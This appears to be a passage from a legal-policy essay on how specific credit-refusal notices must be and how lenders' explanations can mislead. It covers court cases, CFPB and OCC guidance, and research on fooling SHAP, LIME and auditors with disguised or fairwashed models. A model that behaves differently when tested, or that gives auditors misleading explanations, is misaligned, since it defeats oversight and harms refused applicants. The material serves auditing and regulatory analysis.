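The Fifth Circuit asked the better question, because it judged whether a reason was specific by what Congress wanted applicants to be able to do with it, but the Missouri court had stronger evidence because it looked at how a real applicant used her reasons. Together, the rulings suggest that a workable test for anyone trying to correct an error is whether the phrase would lead an ordinary applicant to the entry the lender relied on. "Delinquent history" passes because Higgins could look for late payments in her credit report, and "type of bank accounts" passes because she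 could check which type Penney had recorded. "Credit references are insufficient" fails because it would not lead an applicant to the relevant entry. Both courts reached a defensible result under this test, although each would have rejected some of the other's reasoning.

"Type of bank accounts" is less useful for showing an applicant what to change. Higgins would have had to guess that Penney preferred checking accounts to know that opening one might help. The Missouri court was content to rely on such guesses, which work when a lender's views match common sense. Guesses fail for a machine-learning model like the simulated one in the previous section, in which a younger credit file lowered the risk for some people.

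The evidence about "delinquent history" is also weaker than the court suggested. Higgins complained about the right subject, but Penney's replies added little to what she already knew. The court took her letters as proof that the reason worked, without asking whether she had learned which payments Penney thought were late.

### The case for standard wording

Lenders have good reasons to prefer stock phrases general enough to fit many different cases, and the strongest is legal safety. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects a lender that relies in good faith on the official rules, and a lender that completes the sample form properly complies with the duty to give specific reasons. *Fischl* was a ruling against vagueness, but part of it gave lenders a reason to keep using stock phrases. GMAC lost the Act's protection partly because it had changed the order of the form's words, so a cautious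 lawyer reading the case might well advise clients to copy the form exactly.

A broad phrase like "credit history" is also hard to prove false, whereas a bank that writes "seven inquiries" is wrong if there were six. Regulation B requires reasons to be accurate and specific, but a lender that worries more about accuracy will tend to choose broader words.

Standard wording also makes notices more consistent. If everyone refused for the same factor receives the same phrase, the lender or an examiner can count the reasons and compare how often different groups receive them. Employees who wrote their own letters might explain more to some applicants than to others. Stock phrases are easier to read than a model's technical terms and avoid the errors language models make in prose explanations.

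These arguments support fixed phrases more than broad ones. A bank could keep the standard phrase "number of recent inquiries" for every applicant and have its computer fill in the number used in each case. This would expose the bank to more disputes about its data, but the Senate committee wanted applicants to be able to dispute that data.

It is hard to measure how many notices are too vague. Mortgage lenders report their reasons for refusals to the federal government as codes, one of which is "other", but the share of refusals with that code is an unreliable indicator of vagueness. On a notice, "other" is where a lender writes in a specific reason that the form lacks, so a careful lender could use it more often than a careless one. A lender that always ticks a printed box may be telling applicants very little. A better study would compare each notice's wording with the factors the lender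 actually used, which requires access to the lender's files.

### The CFPB's advice on complex models

The official comments on scorecards date from the 1980s, and it was unclear how they applied to machine-learning models with hundreds of inputs. The CFPB first took a relaxed view, writing in its 2020 blog post *Innovation spotlight* that the rules had "built-in flexibility" that could suit AI. Lenders did not have to describe how a factor had affected the decision or how it related to creditworthiness, and they could give reasons that were not on the sample forms.

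The agency acknowledged some uncertainty in the post. It wanted to explore how the two approved methods for choosing reasons, issued in 1982, apply to newer models, how accurately explanation tools describe those models, and how to describe interacting factors in words consumers understand. It invited lenders to test notices that went beyond the rules, for example by adding interactive features.

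The CFPB then took a stricter position in two circulars, policy statements addressed to the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. In Circular 2022-03 (May 2022), it affirmed that using a complex model does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. It later added a warning to the 2020 post, saying that the post was incomplete and that lenders may not use technology if they cannot give accurate reasons for its decisions.

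The CFPB's (2024) Circular 2023-03, released in September 2023 and published in the Federal Register the following April, covers how specific those reasons must be. In the first of its two examples, a lender refuses an applicant based on a model's use of her profession. The lender might believe that her profession matters because it predicts future earnings, but giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably still be unlawful, since the model used her profession. Dana Reed's letter, which cites "type of occupation", would be better.

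In the second example, a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops or what she buys. "Purchasing history" or "disfavored business patronage" would probably be too vague an explanation. The lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop, its location or the type of goods. The CFPB cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had limited customers' credit because they used businesses such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

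Specific details make a decision much easier to contest. If a notice lists "purchases at pawn shops," a customer who has never been to one knows at once that the lender has the wrong data. If it lists only "purchasing history," she would have to go through every transaction on her account without knowing what to look for.

The CFPB's 2020 post and Circular 2023-03 emphasize different parts of the same official comment, which requires lenders to disclose the actual reason for a decision even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. In 2020 the CFPB stressed that lenders need not explain the connection. In 2023 it stressed that they must disclose the factor however surprising it is, and argued that naming it precisely may matter even more when the connection is not intuitive, because lenders don't have to explain it. The 2023 reading is better for new kinds of data, because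 while most people can guess why late payments count against them, they are unlikely to guess that a lender has looked at where they shop.

The CFPB's circular tightened the rules only on using broad labels and ticking the closest box on a form. It still let lenders name a factor without saying in which direction it counted against the customer. A lender that followed the circular could write "type of goods purchased: garden furniture" without saying whether the customer had bought too much or too little.

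### What still binds lenders

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), along with 65 other guidance documents. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2025), which publishes manuals for consumers' lawyers, the CFPB objected to guidance that adds to the burden of compliance, but did not criticize the content of any particular document. It wanted to review each document before deciding whether to reissue it, and did not intend to prioritize enforcing the withdrawn guidance in the meantime.

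NCLC, which advocates for consumers, argues that the withdrawal of the circulars changes little in court, because they never had the force of law and lawyers can still use their reasoning to persuade a judge. This account of the law is sound, but most refused applicants never sue. For them, it matters more how likely a regulator is to act on a vague notice, and the CFPB also said that it was reducing its enforcement work and leaving more of it to others.

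In April 2026, the CFPB issued a rule amending Regulation B. The CFPB rejected disparate-impact liability, narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted special credit programs for disadvantaged groups, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026). The duty to give reasons and the official comments on it still applied after the rule took effect on July 21.

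Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argued in August that AI models discriminate largely by using neutral-looking data that stand in for a protected trait. A customer who learns that a lender penalized her for shopping in a certain area may have found an example of this, but her case would be weaker if courts accept the CFPB's position on disparate impact.

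Lenders must therefore still follow the statute's requirement to give specific reasons, Regulation B and its official comments, and the note against simply checking the closest reason listed on a form. None of these contains an exception for complex models. An applicant can sue for actual damages, which may include distress and harm to her reputation as a borrower, and for punitive damages if the lender acted recklessly.

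An applicant's chances of challenging a vague phrase depend partly on where she lives. *Fischl* binds the federal trial courts in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, while *Higgins* is a trial court's ruling and binds no other court. *Higgins* may also be less persuasive now because it deferred to the Federal Reserve Board, and in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. A lender could reply that Congress expressly authorized the Board, and later the CFPB, to write these rules.

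### The bank examiners' framework

Bank examiners can also check notices, whether or not an applicant complains. On November 4, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks, issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions. The OCC's announcement is titled *Super Intelligence* (2026), the term the agency now uses for AI following a recent executive order.

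In its framework, the OCC (2026) tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and suggests stronger controls and more human oversight where a failure would do more harm. The framework is mainly for generative AI, such as language models, and for agents that take actions themselves. Guidance that the banking agencies revised in April 2026 covers other models, which would include most machine-learning credit scores. That guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" (quoted in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, 2026).

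Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, covers the part on compliance, where the OCC says that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations but that AI's complexity and opacity may make an outcome harder to explain. A bank may also consider how explainable a system is when assessing the risk of a use. Morrison Foerster points out that the framework sets no enforceable standards, and the firm mentions no test of how specific a reason for refusing credit must be.

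Better Markets criticized the framework later that month, saying the OCC had failed to address the risk that AI models will reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). The group wants independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI.

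The criticism is strongest on enforcement. Examiners matter more now that the circulars have been withdrawn and the CFPB is doing less, and they would benefit from examples like the ones about professions and pawn shops. Guaranteeing an explanation would add less, because refused applicants have had a right to specific reasons for half a century. A bank could satisfy the guarantee with the letter that GMAC sent to Fischl, unless the guarantee also set a level of detail.

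## When the decision-maker picks or invents the reasons

A notice can name a precise factor and still mislead, because the lender that must give the reasons also chooses them. Some lenders' employees have invented reasons to hide unlawful ones. A lender can also legally pick, from several defensible methods of identifying the reasons, the one that produces the reasons least embarrassing to it.

### Citibank's invented reasons

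Between 2015 and 2021, employees in the Citibank unit that manages store credit cards often refused applicants whose surnames ended in -ian or -yan, especially if they lived in or near Glendale, California. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023), the employees took these surnames as a sign of Armenian origin and suspected the applicants of planning to run up charges and leave the country. Citibank disciplined employees who failed to spot and refuse such applicants. Supervisors told staff not to discuss the practice in writing or on recorded phone lines.

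The bank needed a reason it could put in a notice for every refusal. In 2016 one employee, about to refuse an applicant whose surname ended in "-yan", asked a colleague for "some reasons I can use". The colleague suggested several, and one second later the employee settled on "possible credit abuse". In 2018 another employee asked managers how to document these refusals, since staff could not tell customers they were refused "because they are in Glendale".

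Rohit Chopra, then director of the CFPB, said that applicants of Armenian descent could meet all of the bank's criteria and still be given a made-up reason that made the refusal look like their own fault (Chopra, in *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra on Press Call*).

Citibank agreed to pay a $24.5 million penalty and $1.4 million to the people it had refused, without admitting or denying the findings. The CFPB relied on evidence that no single notice could have revealed: internal messages, and a statistical analysis that found Citibank refused applicants with these surnames more often than similar applicants without them.

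The order also required Citibank to monitor what its credit staff wrote and said, and to check its manual decisions for discrimination at least once a year. These duties were due to last until at least November 2028. The CFPB ended the order on October 16, 2025 and waived any alleged breaches of it, according to the agency's case page, *Citibank, N.A.*

### Earnest's missing reasons

Employees at the student lender Earnest who refused an applicant had to pick one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which settled the case, alleges that versions of this menu lacked educational factors that Earnest's models scored, and that employees picked another reason when the real one was missing. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee allegedly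 had to work out why the scoring model had refused the applicant without being able to see how it had reached that result.

Choosing the closest listed reason when the real one is missing is an old violation, and Earnest's software left employees little choice. Some of its menus did not include the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which was a factor in decisions. The Attorney General alleged that Earnest's use of this rate, which ended in one of its models in 2017, penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. A notice that left out the rate therefore kept applicants from learning about a factor they had good grounds to challenge.

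Earnest denied the allegations and agreed to pay $2.5 million, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (July 2025). It also agreed to document every automated decision and keep the documents for four years. For each application, it must store the inputs, the model's prediction and how it used that prediction. It must have methods to ensure that it lends with interpretable models, and it must be able to check every reason on every notice. That last requirement is the most valuable to applicants, because a person's notice can be wrong even when the system is accurate on average.

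### Picking the least awkward list

Paul Novak's bank could lawfully have given him either of two lists of reasons, and only one mentioned his payment history. If the bank knew that its payment data contained many errors, it might prefer to give him the other list.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a decision-maker's freedom to choose the reasons it gives is a serious problem when the two sides have opposing interests. Engineers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation they can get, but a bank that expects a refused customer to use the explanation against it would rather give her one she can't contest.

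Bordt and colleagues show how much freedom the bank has to choose an explanation. Using census data, they applied four attribution methods to one model's prediction about one person and got four markedly different explanations. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in a person's data for the outcome to change. In a German credit dataset, a common type of complex model allowed more than 100 of these for each person. The bank's choice of model can also change the explanation. Two models trained on diabetes data agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their explanations could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed.

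A decision-maker can easily hide a factor through its choice of reference profile. If the applicant and the reference have the same value for a factor, its Shapley value is zero, because switching it changes nothing. Suppose a lender penalizes people from a certain neighborhood. If it compares each refused applicant with approved applicants from the same neighborhood, the penalty disappears from its notices. The lender could defend this as a comparison with similar people, which is often good practice. An American lender would still have to pass the loose "substantially similar" test.

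Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complex model's decision has no single true reason, and that explanations produced after the fact are unsuitable when the parties' interests conflict. Several rankings of the same factors can indeed be equally defensible, but a factor that played no part in the decision is a false reason under any explanation method. A regulator can therefore forbid invented reasons even though more than one accurate list of reasons is possible.

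### Models built to mislead

An auditor who applies an attribution tool to a lender's model faces another risk, which is that the lender built the model to fool the tool. SHAP and LIME work by testing a model on artificial variations of a real person, and many of these variations look unlike anyone in the data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, trained a detector to recognize them. They then built a disguised model, *e*, out of a discriminatory rule, *f*, and a harmless one, *ψ*:

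e(x) = f(x) if *x* looks like a real person, and ψ(x) otherwise

The discriminatory rule used only race in two crime datasets and only gender in the German credit data. The harmless rule used a single decoy factor. The table shows how often the disguise worked.

| Dataset | LIME ranked the decoy first | SHAP no longer ranked race or gender first |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants in Florida | 100% | 84% |
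| Crime rates in US communities | 100% | 100% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% |

SHAP was harder to fool. With two decoys instead of one, the disguise worked for only 67% of the defendants and 71% of the communities. The detector also misclassified some real cases as artificial, so the models built to fool SHAP followed the discriminatory rule in only 75% to 91% of real cases. A lender does not need this trick against applicants, who cannot run SHAP on its model, but could use it to mislead regulators who judge the model by sending it test cases.

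A lender could also show the auditor a different model. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, wrote a program that searches for short lists of if-then rules that imitate a model's decisions but look fairer than the model is. The program prefers the list with the lowest value of:

(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Unfairness here is the difference between two groups' rates of favorable outcomes. Raising β makes the list look fairer, and raising λ makes it shorter.

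On census data, the real model predicted high incomes for men and women at rates 13 percentage points apart. The researchers' chosen list agreed with the model in 90.8% of cases but had a gap of 5.8 points. They also produced separate explanations for 2,634 women who had received the unfavorable result from the model. With the heaviest weight on fairness, the program found a list for each woman that reproduced her result and showed no gap among people similar to her.

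### Whether more detail exposes a false reason

Even level 5 disclosure, which is enough to recompute the decision, may not expose a false reason. A woman who received one of these flattering lists along with her own data could apply the rules, get the lender's result and conclude that the explanation was honest, even though the lender's model had used a different rule.

Less detailed explanations can mislead in the same way. A bank employee might refuse Lena Petrosyan because of her surname and give "number of recent inquiries" as the reason. A level 2 notice would add that she had six inquiries. If her credit report also shows six, the extra detail makes the false reason more convincing. Most applicants have a real weakness, and an employee who wants to lie without being caught will cite it.

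Lying in a level 3 explanation is riskier because the explanation predicts what would happen if the facts were different. But a true prediction can still conceal the reason that matters most. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical lender, Bob, who tells a rejected applicant, Alice, that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and gets the loan. Bob's explanation was true, but he did not tell her that the model would also have accepted her first application if she had been a man.

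More detailed explanations make careless lies easier to catch. An applicant can compare an invented income figure with her pay slips. If Citibank had been required to state a score and a pass mark for everyone it scored, some rejected applicants would have seen that they had passed, so employees would have had to falsify the numbers too or admit that a person had overruled the score. Each added detail is another claim that can be checked against the lender's records and its treatment of other customers. The applicant sees neither, so she may miss a careful lie that an auditor could catch.

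### What one applicant can check

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, prove that a single explanation from a remote service cannot reveal whether the service is lying. They compare the service to a nightclub bouncer who gives a false excuse for turning someone away. Collecting several explanations and looking for contradictions helps in theory, but they calculate that the chance of catching the lie is low in practice.

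| What is wrong | Can one applicant find it? | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The lender used a wrong figure | Yes, if the notice states the figure | The applicant's file and its sources |
| The stated weakness is real but played no part | Rarely | A record of what the model or employee used |
| The lender chose the most convenient method | No | The method it had fixed beforehand, and the results of others |
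| The lender treats a group worse | Rarely | Outcomes for many similar applicants |
| The model behaves differently under test | No | Its real decisions, and preferably its code |

An auditor can miss manipulation even with full access to the code and data. In one test, Hinns and colleagues generated ten counterfactual explanations for each person in a census dataset. The explainer claimed to choose the one that changed the fewest factors, but secretly avoided any that changed sex, marital status or family relationship. An auditor with full access found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, but eight of the first 100 explanations broke the stated rule.

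The explainer can also look at the candidate explanations first and then announce a rule that favors the one it prefers. In one example, picking the explanation with the fewest changes reveals the role of gender, while picking the one with the smallest overall change hides it. Both rules are standard. Rerunning the stated procedure shows that it could have produced the explanation, but not what else the explainer tried and discarded.

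Some known tricks have become easier to detect. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats Slack and colleagues' attack and reports that a new measure, AXE, always scored the correct explanations above the manipulated ones. An auditor would still need a correct explanation to compare with the lender's. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) says that auditing explanations can be useful, but concludes that there is a limit to what any method applied after the fact can guarantee.

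### Fixed methods, records and sampling

Hinns and colleagues therefore trust rules set beforehand more than attempts to detect manipulated explanations. They want anyone who produces an explanation to disclose every setting, declare in advance the random numbers their software will use, and follow a standard method for their industry. For American credit notices, the CFPB could require one reference group and one way of grouping factors. This standard wouldn't suit every model, but it would stop a lender from choosing the method after seeing the results.

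*ExpProof* (2025) describes a way to enforce such a commitment without revealing the model. The lender first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model's weights and to the random numbers, which keeps them secret but makes any later change detectable. With each decision, it supplies a mathematical proof that the committed model made the decision and that the stated method produced the explanation. This would stop a lender from secretly substituting a more favorable model. But the explanation method is LIME, which did little better than chance on FinRegLab's complex models, and a lender could still supply a valid proof for a model trained to fool LIME.

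Records like those Earnest must keep let an auditor compare a notice with what the model did when it made the decision. Such records are less reliable for decisions by employees, who may write down a false reason, as Citibank's did. Outcomes are harder to disguise, and the CFPB found the pattern at Citibank by comparing outcomes across many applicants.

Bordt and colleagues advise examiners to ignore the lender's explanations and test the model directly. This is good advice for finding discrimination by a model, but such a test would have missed the discrimination at Citibank, which came from employees. Testing the model would also not show whether Novak's notice was accurate, and he needs an accurate notice to find a mistake in his file.

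Regulators should therefore also sample notices, and take enough of them to catch uncommon problems. If 8% of cases show a problem, as in Hinns and colleagues' test, a random sample of ten will miss it 43% of the time, and a sample of 36 less than 5% of the time. The regulator should draw the sample itself from the lender's live records. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes how a company could doctor the data it gives an auditor to appear to meet a fairness standard, and studies statistical tests that might catch this.

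In January 2025 the CFPB still expected lenders to rigorously test and validate the reasons they give, according to the law blog Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. The agency now does less enforcement, so more of this checking falls to the states. Massachusetts can demand Earnest's raw data on Massachusetts consumers, but not on anyone else, to check whether the lender is keeping its promises.

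## What a person must know to make each kind of challenge

A refused applicant usually can't detect a careful lie, but she can challenge an honest decision. Dana Reed might argue that the bank had the wrong data, miscalculated her score, used a factor it shouldn't have, or applied a rule that ignored something important about her. She would need different information for each argument. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that the person contesting a decision has to find the error herself, whereas the institution and its developers have to show that the model is reliable overall.

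| Ground of challenge | Lowest level of detail she needs to raise it | What else she needs to win |
|---|---|---|
| The data are wrong | 2, or 1 if she can look up the value elsewhere | Proof of the correct value, and level 3 to show that it changes the result |
| The calculation is wrong | 4 to check the addition, 5 to check the rest | Other people's data, if the score compares people with one another |
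| The law forbids the factor | 1 | Usually nothing more |
| A neutral-looking factor falls harder on one group | 1 | Outcomes for many applicants |
| The factor is irrelevant | 1 | Records showing whether it predicts anything, and a law that requires it to |
| The rule ignores something about her case | 1, if the list of factors is complete | Evidence of the exception, a standard for judging it, and someone with the power to depart from the rule |

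Four of the six rows start at level 1, which partly supports the short notices that Congress accepted in 1976. But in three of those four, the person still needs information that a more detailed explanation of her own score would not give her.

### Wrong data

American law supports this ground best, because Reed can look up many of the figures in her free credit report. How often this helps depends on how many credit files contain mistakes that matter.

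Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to find out. For the FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012), researchers recruited 1,001 people with files at the three national bureaus. Each person went through about three reports with a researcher, who helped them spot possible errors, and then used the ordinary legal procedure to dispute any that might affect their credit scores. Fair Isaac, which develops the FICO score, first recalculated the scores as if every complaint were correct. Where a bureau had accepted only some of the complaints, Fair Isaac recalculated the score again with the changes the bureau had made.

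| Result | People | Share of participants | Share of those who filed a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed an entry that could affect their score | 262 | 26% | 100% |
| Had at least one report changed | 206 | 21% | 79% |
| Got every change they asked for | 97 | 9.7% | 37% |
| Had a score change | 129 | 13% | 49% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | about 52 | 5.2% | 20% |

Disputes therefore usually changed something in the file, but seldom enough to matter to a lender. Only one in five people who filed disputes moved to a better risk tier, which might have brought a cheaper car loan. For more than half of the people whose scores changed, the largest change was under 20 points. But the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. The FTC notes that a single point can move one borrower into the next tier, while 25 points may leave another in the same tier.

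The error rates are rough. Only 3.9% of the people invited took part, although they resembled those who didn't in most of the ways that affect credit scores. Participants mostly disputed entries that hurt them, so the study doesn't measure how many errors help borrowers. When a lender cannot confirm that an account exists, the bureau deletes it, and the broader count includes the deletion as a confirmed error even if the account was real. The FTC may also have missed some errors, because it counted the 56 people whose disputes changed nothing as having no confirmed error.

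The figures are also 14 years old and cover borrowers in general. People who have just been refused credit probably have more damaging entries in their files, and so more chances for a damaging mistake.

Participants had an advantage over Reed because they looked at every entry and had help. The few phrases she has to guide her shorten the search but can also misdirect it, as Paul Novak's list could if it left out payment history.

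Reed also can't tell whether a correction would get her the card. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proposes telling people which data the lender used and letting them run a limited number of alternative figures through the model. Huang and Grote, who consider ready-made counterfactual explanations an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation, suggest something similar. Reed could enter five inquiries instead of seven and learn within seconds that she would still be refused. She might dispute the entries anyway, to protect her next application, but she would not expect the bank to reverse this decision.

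### Wrong calculation

If the bank sent Reed her points for every factor, she could add them up and compare the total with the pass mark. She would still need the scorecard to tell whether seven inquiries should have earned 5 points or 15. Other scoring systems are harder to check because one person's score depends on everyone else's data.

Houston's school district used such a system to rate its teachers between 2011 and 2015. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the software company SAS compared the growth in test scores of each teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty:

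Teacher Gain Index = value-added score ÷ standard error

A teacher who scored below −2 received the lowest of five ratings. Scores of −2.01 and −1.99 therefore led to different ratings, although the teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between them. In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a contract.

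Teachers received a general description of the method, a guide to reading their reports, and a list of their students showing how much of each student's instruction the district credited to the teacher. A teacher could use the list to spot a student they had never taught, but could not recompute the score, because SAS kept its equations and code secret even from the district, which did not audit the results. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher did and still could not reproduce the scores.

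The district admitted that mistakes could happen and said it would not promptly correct them. Changing one teacher's data would mean paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change every other teacher's report. The judge, Stephen Smith, called this "house-of-cards fragility". Even a complete account of her own students' results would not have let a teacher verify her score, because she also needed the data behind all the other scores.

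The teachers' strongest claim was that the district had denied them due process, the fair procedure that the Constitution requires before a government takes someone's liberty or property. A public school teacher's right to the job during the contract counts as property. Under an older Fifth Circuit rule, a school district must explain a dismissal to a teacher in enough detail "to enable him to show any error that may exist". Smith also relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. The Fifth Circuit held that a description of the laboratory's methods, and even a chance to question its director, could not replace an independent test.

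Smith refused to dismiss this claim, but he rejected the teachers' other claims. They had argued that the scores were biased and unstable and had no rational connection to good teaching. He replied that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and noted that one of the teachers' own experts had agreed that the scores correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. The teachers could therefore insist on a way to check that SAS had calculated the scores correctly, but they could not insist that the district use a better measure.

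The case never reached a final judgment. In October 2017 the district agreed to stop using the system and to pay $237,000 in legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The American Federation of Teachers said the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

The opinion is persuasive about what checking a calculation requires, but it rests on due process, which binds governments, so a customer of a private bank cannot use it to demand a scorecard. Full disclosure to each person also may not be the best remedy. An independent expert with everyone's test scores could rerun the analysis and tell a teacher whether her rating was correct, without giving her thousands of students' records. That would catch errors, but it would not give the teacher the right that the controllers had under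 *Banks* to test the evidence on their own behalf.

### An unlawful or irrelevant factor

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by marital status, so an applicant whose notice listed "marital status" as a reason would already have most of the evidence she needed. Few lenders would give that reason. More often they cite a factor that looks lawful but may disadvantage a protected group, and the applicant has to show that it does.

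In the 1970s, Amoco refused a woman named Cherry a gasoline credit card. One of the reasons in its letter was "our previous credit experience in your immediate geographical area". Cherry was white and lived in a mostly nonwhite part of Atlanta. She sued in April 1978, claiming that the geographical factor was racially discriminatory and that Amoco's reasons were false, misleading or not specific enough (*Cherry v. Amoco Oil Co*, US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, 1979, an early ruling in the case).

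The trial revealed much more than the letter had. In *Cherry v. Amoco Oil Co* (1980), Judge Orinda Evans of the US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia found that Amoco's computer scored 38 factors, including a rating of the applicant's ZIP code from 1 to 5. Cherry's ZIP code was rated 1, the worst. If it had been rated 3 or higher and nothing else had changed, she would have got the card.

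This was level 3 information, and it proved that Amoco had refused her the card because of her ZIP code. She still lost, because she also had to show that the ratings hurt black applicants as a group more than others. Her expert compared ZIP codes and found that Amoco refused a larger share of applicants in areas with a higher share of nonwhite residents. Evans found two flaws in this evidence. It measured the effect of all 38 factors together, so the pattern might have come from income or occupation. It also used data on each area's residents, who may differ from the people who apply for a gasoline card.

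Cherry could hardly have done better on the second point. The law generally barred lenders from asking applicants their race, so Amoco had no record of it. That rule protects applicants from discrimination but also makes discrimination harder to prove.

Evans then looked for a pattern herself. Amoco had given low ratings to every mostly nonwhite ZIP code in central Atlanta, and close to 70% of the metropolitan area's black residents lived in those ZIP codes. But most of the low-rated ZIP codes were majority white, and 60% of their residents were white. She saw no distinct racial pattern.

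The 60% figure is weaker evidence for Amoco than it looks. Suppose a city has 1,000 black and 3,000 white residents, and 700 of the black residents and 1,050 of the white residents live in low-rated areas. Those areas are 60% white, yet the ratings penalize 70% of black residents and only 35% of white residents. Evans recognized that the right comparison was the share of each group affected. She suggested limiting the comparison to people with enough income to qualify for a card, but neither side had given her the data.

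One person's notice cannot show a pattern across applicants. Cherry would have received the same score and the same letter whether Amoco's ratings penalized both races equally often or one of them twice as often as the other. More detail about her own application would not have shown her which was true. Without the notice, though, she would not have known that her address had counted at all.

Government agencies are in a better position because they can demand a lender's records. The FTC also brought discrimination charges against Amoco, which agreed to pay a $200,000 civil penalty and offer credit to qualified consumers, according to the FTC's press release *Amoco to settle discrimination charges*. Private plaintiffs' legal position has become less certain because in April 2026 the CFPB rejected the reading of the Act accepted in Evans, under which a lender could be liable for a practice's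 effects without intending to discriminate.

A person may also object that a factor is irrelevant. That objection alone was not enough in Cherry's case or the Houston teachers'. Cherry might fairly have said that her neighbors' unpaid bills had nothing to do with her. But Amoco would not have had to show that its ZIP code ratings improved its predictions unless she had first shown that the ratings hurt one race more than others. The Houston teachers also failed when they argued that their scores measured teaching poorly.

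### An exception the rule ignores

A rule can use correct data, lawful factors and correct calculations and still get a case wrong because it omits a relevant fact. Often the person affected already knows that fact, as Terry Fischl knew about his mortgage. They need to find out that the rule omits it, and then need someone who can take it into account.

Idaho's Medicaid program pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community. Each year the state sets a budget for each of about 3,600 participants. The *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) of the US District Court for the District of Idaho in *K.W. v. Armstrong* describes the process. An assessor interviews the participant and usually a guardian or relative, then records on a form how much help the person needs with tasks such as eating and dressing. Software starts from a fixed sum and adds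 or subtracts an amount for each answer. For one participant, K.C., it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments.

That starting sum had once been $54,965, Courthouse News reported. The ACLU of Idaho's *Class action complaint* alleged that the state had cut some budgets by as much as 42% without explaining why. In 2014 the judge, Lynn Winmill, ruled that the state's notice gave only a "general explanation that several factors may have affected their individual budget", as quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014). The notice did not tell participants which factors had changed their budgets.

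The state's own employees estimated that the formula would set budgets too low for 10% to 15% of participants, which meant hundreds of people. The state also built the formula on poor data. It started with 3,512 participants' records, but errors and gaps left only 733 that its statistical software could use.

Until the state abolished the practice, employees reconsidered budgets when participants asked, and they raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed. Those participants presumably had better grounds than most, so the figure can't be applied to all budgets. Still, the employees found many cases that the formula had handled badly.

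Participants could still appeal, but a manager could raise a budget only if "health and safety" required it. Nobody had defined the phrase, and participants who lost were not told why. At a later stage, a hearing officer could send a care plan back for review but could not change the budget. A better explanation of the formula would not have solved this problem, because a participant might know exactly which need the formula had missed and still not know what she had to prove, or not find anyone able to correct the omission.

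Winmill's decision rests on a line of public benefits cases that begins with *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). In that case, the Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients notice of its reasons and a hearing before it stops their payments. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a court decides what procedure is required by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of error, how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and what the safeguard would cost the government. Courts can use this test to decide how detailed an explanation must be in each case. More detail is easier to justify when the stakes and the error rate are high, as they were in Idaho.

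Winmill ordered the state to define "health and safety" and specify what evidence would meet the standard. He also ordered it to test its formula regularly and find each participant a suitable representative before confirming a cut. *Goldberg* had recognized that few people who depend on benefits are secure, informed and persistent enough to pursue an appeal. In Idaho, 859 participants had no guardian and did not live with a close relative. One care coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice.

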